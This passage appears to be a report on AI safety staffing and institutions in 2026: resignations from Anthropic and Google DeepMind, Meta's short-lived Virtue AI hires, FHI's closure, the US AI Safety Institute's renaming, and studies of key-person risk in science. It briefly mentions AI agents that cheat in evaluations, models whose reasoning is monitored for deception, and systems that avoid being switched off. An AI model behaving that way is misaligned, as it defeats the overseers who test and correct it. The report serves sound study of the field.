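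Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that also named self-improvement as a main reason to slow down and proposed giving independent auditors the same access as employees. He and Coxon, who had left the company, agreed about much of the danger but disagreed about whether Anthropic should keep building more capable models until other companies agreed to slow down.

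Anthropic lost no safety staff when Coxon left, and his warning may have increased the field's influence. More than 100 million people saw his posts, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded to them by saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. It's unknown how many people the posts persuaded to work on safety.

### A resignation over a military contract

Alex Turner's departure from Google DeepMind earlier in 2026 was also a protest, but over a different decision. Turner (2026) writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he spent months trying to stop Google from giving the Pentagon its AI without binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight and sent it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who passed it to policy staff. At the end of April the press reported that Google had signed a deal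 allowing "any lawful government purpose". The deal reportedly included language against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but Turner considers that language unenforceable.

Turner argues that the deal also weakens protection against misaligned AI. By default, nobody in a secure military data centre would be trained to monitor the model's written reasoning for deception, and Google would not receive the data. The military could train its own people, and Turner hopes it does.

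Turner concludes that a "seat at the table" is worth little, since safety-minded staff could not get one binding provision into a contract that mattered so much to them. His essay contains some evidence against this. Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone technology after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. Turner omits most private conversations and warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of them.

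He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote the essay. The field had lost his research for at least that period, although he still intended to work on AI safety.

### Anthropic's quarrel with its former allies

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, which saw the company as an ally for most of its history. By the time Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, some prominent members of the community had broken with the company. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on AI that improves itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew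 considered it the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

Adler did not say how many researchers he meant, and other people in the field still choose to work at Anthropic. The critics' complaints are more specific than his remark suggests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces several from Nathan Calvin. He said that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control, and that it had shared a draft federal bill that would override important parts of state AI law. Amodei replied by citing decisions that had hurt the company, including a delay to its Mythos model, strict filtering of biological information and its dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models.

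Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. A spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision and was trying to make AI companies compete on safety. Five people are a small sample for a company with more than 5,000 employees, but their complaint is plausible even if hardly anyone has left, because rapid hiring elsewhere in a company can reduce a safety team's influence. If Anthropic still had only the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted in March, they would have made up less than 2.4% of its employees by November.

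The quarrel could also make it harder for Anthropic to hire. Anthropic has attracted researchers who would not work for other developers, and it was the most common destination for safety staff leaving OpenAI in 2024. Benton left for METR, and Engels chose METR over an offer from Anthropic. Two people are too few to show a trend, but Anthropic used to be able to count on people like them.

### Meta and Virtue AI

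Meta tried to build safety capacity by hiring an existing team. In June 2026 it recruited Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the three founders of Virtue AI, along with other staff from the start-up, which tested AI systems for weaknesses. They were to stress-test and improve Meta's safety measures, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*. McAleese (2025) listed five technical safety staff at Meta. If that was roughly right, the new hires would have been a large addition.

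Virtue AI's products automatically attacked AI systems to find their flaws, and blocked some harmful behaviour in running systems. People Matters reports that Li and Song were to answer to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, who heads Meta's longer-established research lab. This would have split the founders between two parts of the company from the start.

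On 2 October, Meta confirmed that it was letting the group go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) puts this four months after they joined, though the press had reported their hiring only 99 days earlier. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, blamed clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment and the risks of frontier models.

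That explanation could cover anything from a personality conflict to a dispute over how much testing a model needs before release. Without the founders' account, the episode is poor evidence that Meta cares less about safety. It more strongly suggests that hiring a team's members isn't enough to get a working team. The members also need authority, access to models and colleagues who will act on their findings, and three months is hardly enough time to establish any of these.

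Most of the team's destinations are not public. According to a South Korean news report, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), Song is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-directs a research centre there. She therefore has a place to continue her research. The field may still have lost capacity when Meta hired the founders of Virtue AI, which had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute, NIST. If the start-up could not carry on without its leaders, those clients lost an outside supplier in June and may not have regained it after the split in October.

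### What counts of departures leave out

Newspapers publish lists of people who have quit AI companies over safety, such as the one in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026), but not of people who join safety teams, because a new job is seldom news. In *Switching to AI Safety*, a post on his personal blog, Irpan (2024) announced that he had moved to Google DeepMind's safety team after eight years in robotics. His arrival was enough to offset one resignation in the team's headcount, but it attracted far less attention than a resignation does.

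The publicised departures are also few enough to be ordinary turnover. McAleese's list gives Google DeepMind 30 technical safety staff. If 10% leave in a normal year, that is three people, the same number who left publicly in 2026 (Turner, Engels and Chughtai). McAleese's count is probably too low, and a bigger team would lose more people in a normal year. At Anthropic, 10% of 119 would be about 12 departures a year, but only one from its safety team, Benton's, is described here. People also leave without telling anyone why, so publicised exits are a minimum, and we can't tell from them whether turnover has risen.

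Even a full count of the people who joined and left one developer would not show what happened to the field as a whole. The following figures are invented and describe a safety team that starts the year with 100 people.

| Movement during the year | People | Change in the team | Change in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired from other safety organisations | 15 | +15 | 0 |
| Hired from outside AI safety | 10 | +10 | +10 |
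| Moved in from the company's other teams | 3 | +3 | +3 |
| Left for other safety organisations | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Left AI safety altogether | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Reassigned to product work | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| **Net change** | | **+11** | **+4** |

If three of the 12 people who left the company publicly explained why, a newspaper reader would think the safety team was shrinking, while the company could truthfully announce that the team had grown by 11%. Neither the news coverage nor the announcement would show that the field had gained only four people, or that five of the team's staff had moved to product work within the company.

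No frontier developer publishes figures like these. McAleese and Glass.ai counted different things at Anthropic, so the gap between their counts doesn't measure hiring. The field as a whole grew between 2022 and 2025, but it is unknown whether safety teams at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta gained or lost people in 2026.

Public resignations skew the picture of opinion as well as of numbers, because less worried people have less reason to leave and less to announce if they do. Rohin Shah, who heads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that he expected researchers to see problems coming, and that they could already work on hard ones such as overseeing systems more capable than people. He had his own reasons to think well of his team's prospects, and he spoke before the incidents of 2026. Still, an account of opinion at Google DeepMind based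 only on Engels, Chughtai and Turner would omit his view.

A better measure would follow the same people over time, by listing everyone who wrote safety papers at each developer in 2024, finding out where they worked two years later, and counting the new names on the 2026 papers. This would capture moves to nonprofits and governments and show how long people stay. But a company that had become more secretive would look like one that had lost its researchers. Glass.ai could avoid that error by repeating its March 2026 search every year with the same definitions.

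## The Future of Humanity Institute and the US AI Safety Institute

Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in April 2024, although the institute had never managed to spend a large part of its biggest grant. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, still exists under another name, but it lost two directors between April and July 2026 and was reportedly ordered to stop publishing its test results. Each institute was part of a larger organisation that employed its staff and controlled its accounts, so it could lose capacity without losing a funder.

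### What FHI gave AI safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study the largest questions about humanity's future. For some years it had only three salaried researchers besides him. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes how AI came to dominate its work. Bostrom started a book on threats to human survival in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, when few academics took the subject seriously.

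FHI's researchers formalised two ideas that AI safety still relies on. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Others at FHI modelled how a race between AI projects could push them to neglect safety, and worked on systems that would not learn to resist human interruption.

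Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to start an AI governance programme, which became the institute's largest team. FHI also organised the workshop that led to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Dario Amodei co-wrote the report, and its first author, Miles Brundage, later led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team.

Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. Its Research Scholars Programme, which opened in 2018, let promising young researchers spend two years at the institute, and a scholarship scheme supported doctoral students across the university.

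### Money that FHI could not spend

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, which Sandberg calls the largest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. Between 2005 and 2016, FHI's main backers were a school within the university, the insurer Amlin and some private donors, who together gave a little over £4 million. If each of the 40 staff FHI had at its peak cost £80,000 a year (an illustrative figure), the grant alone could have paid for the whole institute for about four years.

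But FHI belonged to the faculty and could not hire without it. Sandberg says the faculty lacked the administrative capacity to process the hiring that the grant allowed. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

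In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. Such a freeze shrinks an organisation without dismissals. If a quarter of the staff leave each year and are not replaced, which is plausible where many have short contracts, 40 people become 30 after one year and about 13 after four. The remaining researchers also have fewer colleagues to work with and less reason to stay. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

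People from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blame the faculty for its closure, but the university did not explain the decision. FHI's closing statement refers to growing "administrative headwinds", and Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The university called the closure a difficult decision, thanked the researchers for an important contribution and said that others at Oxford would probably continue to work in the field. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* says only that the closure appeared to result from decisions by the faculty.

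The faculty may have had a reasonable case that it never made in public. A philosophy faculty exists mainly to teach and study philosophy, and FHI wanted it to recruit biologists and computer scientists at short notice. Sandberg warns that his history is not impartial, and he accepts that FHI was partly to blame. He compares FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole in the reef, and says that a growing organisation also has to develop its relations with its surroundings.

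Bostrom's reputation may also have mattered. In January 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. The apology came too late to explain the freeze, which began in 2020, but it came before the decision on contracts. No public evidence shows whether it affected that decision.

### Where FHI's people and research went

The governance programme survived because it left FHI in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Ben Garfinkel, who had been on the original team, later led it. Dafoe went to Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, another early member, became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Robert Long, who had run FHI's work on digital minds, co-founded a nonprofit on that subject.

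These are well-known people, and nobody appears to have published a list of where all 40 or so went. Sandberg writes that the junior researchers have done "great things" and that former staff started several nonprofits. This is encouraging but too vague to support a count. Most of the loss to Oxford came before the closure, in the years when people left and the faculty would not let FHI replace them.

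Some of FHI's work has no obvious successor. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which an FHI administrator helped to set up in 2012, covers similar risks, and Forethought studies similar questions outside a university. Programmes such as MATS train far more AI safety researchers than FHI did, but they mostly place people with a mentor on a definite project. FHI let young researchers spend two years finding out which problem was worth working on, in the same offices as philosophers, mathematicians and biologists.

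FHI's affiliation with Oxford also helped make AI risk a respectable subject when many academics laughed at it. The affiliation mattered less by 2024, when governments had their own AI safety institutes. The field probably lost more from the four years when FHI had money but could not use it than from the closure itself.

### The US institute loses its first name

President Joe Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, following his executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The institute was meant to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies and researchers together, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It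 had no power to make companies submit their models or to stop a release.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office in January 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February and later joined Anthropic. The same month, the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 probationary employees. New federal employees usually spend a year or two on probation, during which the government can dismiss them more easily. Cuts to probationary staff therefore affect the newest organisations most, and the institute was 15 months old. The number of people it lost is not public.

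On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was more hopeful and called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

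MacKenzie was mostly right about technical testing. The mandate Lutnick announced still included evaluating models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It added duties that had little to do with safety, such as comparing American and foreign AI and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considered excessive.

By March 2026 these newer duties were prominent. Slides from NIST (2026) give CAISI five focus areas:

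- encouraging the use of AI throughout the American economy
- helping American AI to win acceptance abroad
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

None of the five items on the list mentions AI systems that act against their operators' intentions. CAISI's staff did address the problem in a research blog article on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. But a researcher who wanted more money for such work would have had trouble using the list to justify the request.

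A second renaming, in autumn 2026, was less substantive. After Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that, for now, the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one.

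### Leaders and money in 2026

In April 2026 the government appointed Collin Burns as director, then made him leave within days. Burns had co-written the Superalignment team's weak-to-strong paper before moving to Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which relays a *Washington Post* report, the White House had realised that he used to work there. A government has reason to worry about a tester's loyalty to a company whose models he will test, but a strict rule against former employees would leave few qualified candidates, because many of the people who know frontier models well have worked for a company that makes them.

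Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) calls his departure abrupt. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that an official told the press everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman became acting director while remaining head of NIST. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

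The centre's budget is about $10 million a year. At an assumed $250,000 per person for salary and overheads, that would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. Its headcount is not public, but it has continued to recruit. In March 2026 it invited AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). In June NIST created a staff page for a research scientist on its Applied Systems team.

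In 2026, the administration sought to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million for the 2027 financial year, NIST budget slides show, even though it wanted to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from about $844 million to $729 million. Congress would have to approve the increase. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reports. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs far more, close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

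### What the centre still does, and what it no longer publishes

The renamed centre has kept much of its technical work. Its scientists test unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's current mandate, which includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security. The same page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026.

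The public sees less of this work than it did. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd (2026) also noted that Trump's recent executive order on advanced AI gave instructions to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. This suggests some responsibility for testing may be moving to bodies that publish less. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

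The centre has apparently stopped regularly publishing results about particular frontier models, but the Associated Press's statement in November that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the data company Scale released DualChem, a test of the chemical risks of AI models that it made through a partnership with the centre. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), announced on 24 November, NIST asks for public comment on the centre's draft guidance. ("Uplift" is the extra ability that a model gives someone, for example to make a weapon.)

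Unpublished tests can still be useful, because a developer that learns of a flaw can fix it before release. But outside researchers can't check the methods against the results or build on them, and the public can't find out whether a company ignored a warning. Outsiders also find it harder to tell whether the centre is still doing good work, so a loss of skill could go unnoticed for a long time.

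Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that the centre, which is small and obscure, could gain prominence and money from being close to the president. Both could happen, and if the centre grew but had less freedom to report bad news, its real capacity would be smaller than its size suggested.

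### What each host controlled

Oxford and the US government held different powers over the groups they hosted.

| | FHI | The US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Ample, but partly unspent | About $10 million a year, which Congress decides |
| Staff | The faculty stopped all hiring in 2020 | Still recruiting, but the White House removed a director |
| Subject of the work | Largely FHI's own choice | The government rewrote the mandate in 2025 |
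| Publication | Free | The government reportedly stopped reports on frontier models |
| Chance of leaving the host | Good for a team with its own funder | Poor, because the host provides its official standing |

Donor money did not give FHI the right to hire, so Open Philanthropy could have doubled its grant after 2020 without adding one researcher. The governance programme was able to leave because its main assets were its people and their reputations, which could move with them, and because philanthropists were willing to support it elsewhere. It also left in 2021, while it was still a large team, and so had much more to move than a group that waits until its contracts run out.

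The American centre can't leave in the same way. Its staff could found a nonprofit or join METR, and the field would keep their skills. But companies show the centre their unreleased models partly because it belongs to the government. A nonprofit would have to negotiate its own access and do without the centre's links to the intelligence agencies. If the centre closed, the country could therefore lose most of what made the staff's work there valuable, even if they all stayed in AI safety. Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but a permanent body can still have a small budget, no director and no permission to publish its results.

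Hosts also give a lot in return for this control. Oxford lent its prestige to FHI, a tiny group of philosophers, and a school within the university paid for most of FHI's first decade. NIST gave the new US AI Safety Institute access to experienced scientists and a reputation for neutral measurement. Independent organisations have to build up this kind of support slowly or do without it.

A government host can also let an institute grow. The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget, or roughly $80 million a year, according to the Associated Press. In 2025 the institute's website gave a similar budget of £66 million a year and reported more than 100 technical staff, about twice McAleese's estimate. Britain also took the word "safety" out of its institute's name in 2025, but it did not cut the work. The institute depends on ministers as much as the American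 centre depends on the White House, but so far it has had the support of both the Conservative government that founded it in 2023 and the Labour government that followed.

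## Key-person risk and what other sciences show about it

A well-funded organisation with a supportive host can still fail if too much depends on one person. Key-person risk is high in AI safety partly because its organisations are small. The technical organisations on McAleese's list average nine staff. A group that size usually has only one or two people senior enough to lead research, and often one of them founded it, hired the others and knows the donors.

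Dependence on one researcher can develop without anyone planning it. A researcher publishes a promising idea, a funder pays for more work on it, and people who like the idea apply to join. Later grants and hires build on the earlier ones. The arrangement is efficient while the researcher stays, because donors have only one person to assess and junior staff know whom to ask for advice.

### What a successor can inherit

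A new leader gets the old one's title, budget and contracts immediately. Other things are harder to pass on.

| What the leader holds | What a successor can take over | What usually leaves with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Written plans, code and unfinished papers | Judgement about which results matter and when to drop an idea |
| Donors' trust | Current grants, and some goodwill if the donors already know the successor | Donors' confidence in the leader's own judgement |
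| Power to recruit | The organisation's name and the jobs it can offer | Applicants who wanted to work with that person |
| Tacit knowledge | Whatever colleagues learned by working with the leader | Skills that nobody else has practised |

At OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki succeeded Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist, but his appointment could not restore the influence that the Superalignment team had through Sutskever before the board crisis. An organisation is less vulnerable to such a loss if it has several leaders whom outsiders trust. Nick Bostrom's institute closed, but its governance team, which had its own leaders and supporters, outlived it.

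Tacit knowledge is the hardest of these to see from outside. A paper might report the one training method that worked, while the researcher remembers 19 others that failed and roughly why. A successor who has only the paper may spend months retrying some of the methods that failed.

### The bus factor

Software engineers have a rough measure of key-person risk, the bus factor or truck factor. It is usually defined as the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a bus before the project stalls, a definition that *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022) attributes to Coplien. A lower number means a more fragile project. Resignations count too.

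Suppose a safety group has four researchers and six essential kinds of work, and stalls when three or more of those kinds have nobody left to do them.

| Work | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Choosing research questions | Ana |
| Raising money | Ana |
| Arranging access to models | Ana, Ben |
| Maintaining the testing software | Ben |
| Running experiments | Ben, Chloe |
| Training new staff | Chloe, Dev |

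If Ana leaves, two kinds of work stop, and no other single departure stops more than one. If Ana and Ben both leave, four stop, so the group's bus factor is two. Teaching Dev to arrange model access and maintain the software would raise it to three, because losing any two people would then stop at most two kinds of work.

The group's bus factor depends heavily on what counts as stalling. If the group can't survive without raising money, its bus factor is one, however much Dev learns about software.

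The bus factor also leaves out how likely people are to leave together. If Ana and Ben each have a 10% chance of leaving in a given year and decide independently, the chance that both leave is 1%. If Ben has a 50% chance of following Ana when she leaves, it rises to 5%. Close colleagues often leave together, as Sutskever and Jan Leike did in May 2024.

Researchers estimate the number for real software projects from records of who wrote which code. The method in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) assigns each file to the developers who know it best, then looks for the smallest group who are the main authors of at least half the files. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) checked such estimates by asking developers whether their projects would be in trouble without the people named. Developers of 24 projects (39%) agreed and developers of 27 disagreed,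 in 21 cases saying that others could take over.

The bus factor may therefore exaggerate the danger, because it counts only the people who have done the work and leaves out those who could learn it. Some people who leave also come back. *Myth* (2024), which disputes the idea that losing core developers is critical for open-source projects, cites research by Calefato and colleagues in which developers who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. But newcomers can take over an open-source project because anyone can read its code, and they can't do that with an AI company's private models and unpublished experiments.

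### When a leading scientist dies

The damage from a departure in AI safety is hard to measure. The field has few agreed measures of output, and a leader who quits may be leaving because the work was already going badly. Economists have avoided the second problem in other sciences by studying sudden deaths, whose timing is unrelated to how the research was going.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. Their average age was 57. The economists found 5,267 of the scientists' coauthors on medical school faculties and matched almost all of them with similar scientists whose eminent coauthors had not died. They compared how much the two groups published, giving more weight to papers in often-cited journals.

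After a star scientist's death, coauthors' output fell by about 8%, or about 5% excluding papers written with the star. The journal version, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010), gives the same range. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, perhaps because coauthors could at first keep using the star's last ideas and their existing grants. Output showed no sign of recovering.

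Each star had 47 of these coauthors on average. If all 47 were equally productive, a 5% fall in their output would equal the loss of about two and a half researchers, in addition to the star.

The economists also tried to find out what the coauthors had lost. One possibility was influence, since a famous scientist can help colleagues get grants and introduce them to one another. But coauthors of stars who had sat on government grant panels did no worse than the rest, and neither did the stars' former trainees. The decline was larger among coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's: 12.2% according to the paper's text, or about 17% based on the coefficients in its table, compared with 6.5% for the others. The economists concluded that coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, but they described the case as circumstantial and could not rule out other kinds of influence, such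 as favours from journal editors.

The effect was larger for coauthors earlier in their careers and was not detectable among those with more than 25 years' experience. The sample excluded graduate students and postdoctoral researchers unless they later joined a faculty. Most of the coauthors were established scientists, many with their own laboratories and grants. AI safety has many newcomers who learn as apprentices, so the study may understate what they lose when a mentor leaves.

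### Newcomers to a dead scientist's field

The physicist Max Planck thought new ideas win when their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this by studying everyone who worked on a dead scientist's subjects, not only the scientist's coauthors.

The economists studied 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003, including some who died after long illnesses. For each important paper from a star's last five years, software collected other papers on similar topics, by any author, and each collection counted as a subfield. The economists then compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive.

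After a star died, papers by their collaborators fell by 20.7% and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise more than made up for the fall because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. It built up gradually and was large enough to offset the collaborators' decline by the fifth year. The economists estimate that the total rose by 5.2%, but this is too imprecise to rule out no change. The estimate also leaves out the star's own papers, which are the most direct loss.

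The additional papers were unusually good, judged by citations. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%, but no more papers in the least cited quarter. Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

These newcomers moved their effort from other subjects and did not publish more in total, so science as a whole may have gained little. AI safety would still gain from such a shift, for example if a machine learning researcher gave up work on image recognition to study deceptive models.

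AI safety may attract fewer such people, though. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, many of whom could move to a neighbouring biomedical subject without changing employer or funder. The AI safety field has a few thousand people at most. Many more could come from machine learning, but they would often have to change jobs as well as subjects.

Azoulay and colleagues also found signs that surviving collaborators can keep newcomers out. Fewer outsiders entered close-knit subfields and those where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. Many of these differences were not statistically significant, and they are correlations, so they don't prove that anyone blocked entry. But blocked entry would matter more in a field with one dominant funder, especially if that funder takes advice mainly from a departed leader's friends.

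### Losing scientists and losing buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares what people and facilities contribute to research in German and Austrian universities, using the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the Allied bombing of university buildings. Neither shock was a response to a department's scientific performance, since the government dismissed people for their ancestry or politics and the bombers had other targets.

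| Loss | Immediate fall in output | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of human capital (the scientists and their skills) | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
| 10% of physical capital (the facilities) | 0.05 standard deviations | The fall did not persist |

The table shows that losing scientists did four times as much immediate damage as losing the same share of facilities, measured in standard deviations, which reflect how widely output usually varies. Dismissing star scientists did much more harm than dismissing others. Waldinger attributes this to the stars' ability to attract other successful scientists, which supports the idea that a successor cannot easily take over someone's power to recruit.

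Waldinger measured the output of the universities that lost scientists. Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and continued their research, so a lasting loss to a German university could be a gain for an American one. His figures therefore measure the capacity lost to an organisation better than the capacity lost to the field. The dismissals resemble OpenAI's situation after 2024 more closely than the deaths examined in other studies do, though resigning from a company is very different from fleeing persecution.

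The comparison between people and facilities is harder to apply today because much of modern science needs expensive equipment, and AI research needs a great deal of computing power. A university could often continue research in another building, but a team that needs thousands of advanced chips to study a frontier model has no comparable substitute.

### What a funding gap does to staff

A key person may also leave because the money arrives late. American life scientists often depend on grants from one government agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its most common research grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years. Scientists can apply to renew it, but the renewal sometimes comes after the old grant has run out.

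*Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020), a study of these delays, found that affected laboratories cut their spending by more than 20% in an average month over two years, and by more than 90% at the lowest point. Most of the reduction was in payments to employees. Scientists with other grants made smaller cuts.

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used tax and earnings records to compare staff in laboratories whose funding was interrupted for more than 30 days with staff in laboratories that had no such interruption. In laboratories with only one R01 grant, an interruption raised the chance that an employee was later not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to about 10.5%.

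About half of the extra people appear to have left the country for good. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* reports that they were also 90% less likely to publish, so most probably had not moved to a foreign laboratory. In the example, American science permanently loses about three people out of 200 when funding is delayed by a month or more.

Three in 200 is a small share, but a late renewal is a much milder shock than the collapse of a funder. The finding fits the experience of FTX's grantees better than that of Open Philanthropy's, whose existing grants continued during its pause. Tham's earlier result also gives a practical reason to want several funders, because a laboratory with a second grant can keep paying people while it waits for the first to be renewed.

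### Organisational forgetting

Organisations can lose know-how even if they keep their buildings and documents. Some of the clearest evidence comes from manufacturing, because factories make the same product repeatedly and record what each unit costs.

Economists used to assume that a manufacturer's costs fall as the total number of units it has ever built rises. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that this did not fit data on commercial aircraft. A model in which experience fades did much better. In simple form:

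experience next year = share retained × experience this year + aircraft built this year

Suppose a factory retains 80% of its experience each year and builds ten aircraft a year. Its experience settles at 50 units (0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50). If production stops for two years, experience falls to 40 and then 32. If costs fall by 20% whenever experience doubles, the next aircraft will cost about 15% more than the last one before the stoppage, whereas under the older theory a break in production could not raise the cost.

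Benkard also found that only some of a company's experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. A team that tests AI models before release may face a similar problem. It repeats much of its work for each new model, but some of its methods stop working when the design changes.

Later research suggests that keeping know-how depends more on who stays than on whether work stops. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a study of strikes at the makers of two airliners, the MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011. Costs rose slightly just before and after each strike, then quickly returned to normal. The striking workers may have forgotten some skills, but managers and supervisors kept working and still knew how to build the aircraft. A strike may be too short to reveal slow forgetting, so the study doesn't refute Benkard's finding. But it suggests that an organisation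 can lose much of its output for a time without losing its know-how if the people who understand how the parts fit together stay.

Research is less repetitive than building aircraft, so a cost curve is a poor guide to how fast an alignment team forgets. The comparison works better for safety testing, security and running large experiments, where a team does similar work many times. A company that dissolves such a team and later hires a new one should expect to pay the new team to relearn some of what the old one knew.

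### What carries over to AI safety

This evidence suggests that losing a leading researcher does lasting damage to an organisation. Coauthors of scientists who died did not recover their former output, and German universities did not soon make up for the scientists they had dismissed. The field's prospects are better, because newcomers eventually replaced the work of the dead scientists' collaborators, and researchers who leave one employer can continue their work at another.

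Deaths are an imperfect comparison for departures like Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic, where he could resume much of his research. His former colleagues could still read his papers, but confidentiality rules limited what they could discuss with him. They may therefore have lost some of what coauthors lose when a scientist dies, while his new colleagues gained it.

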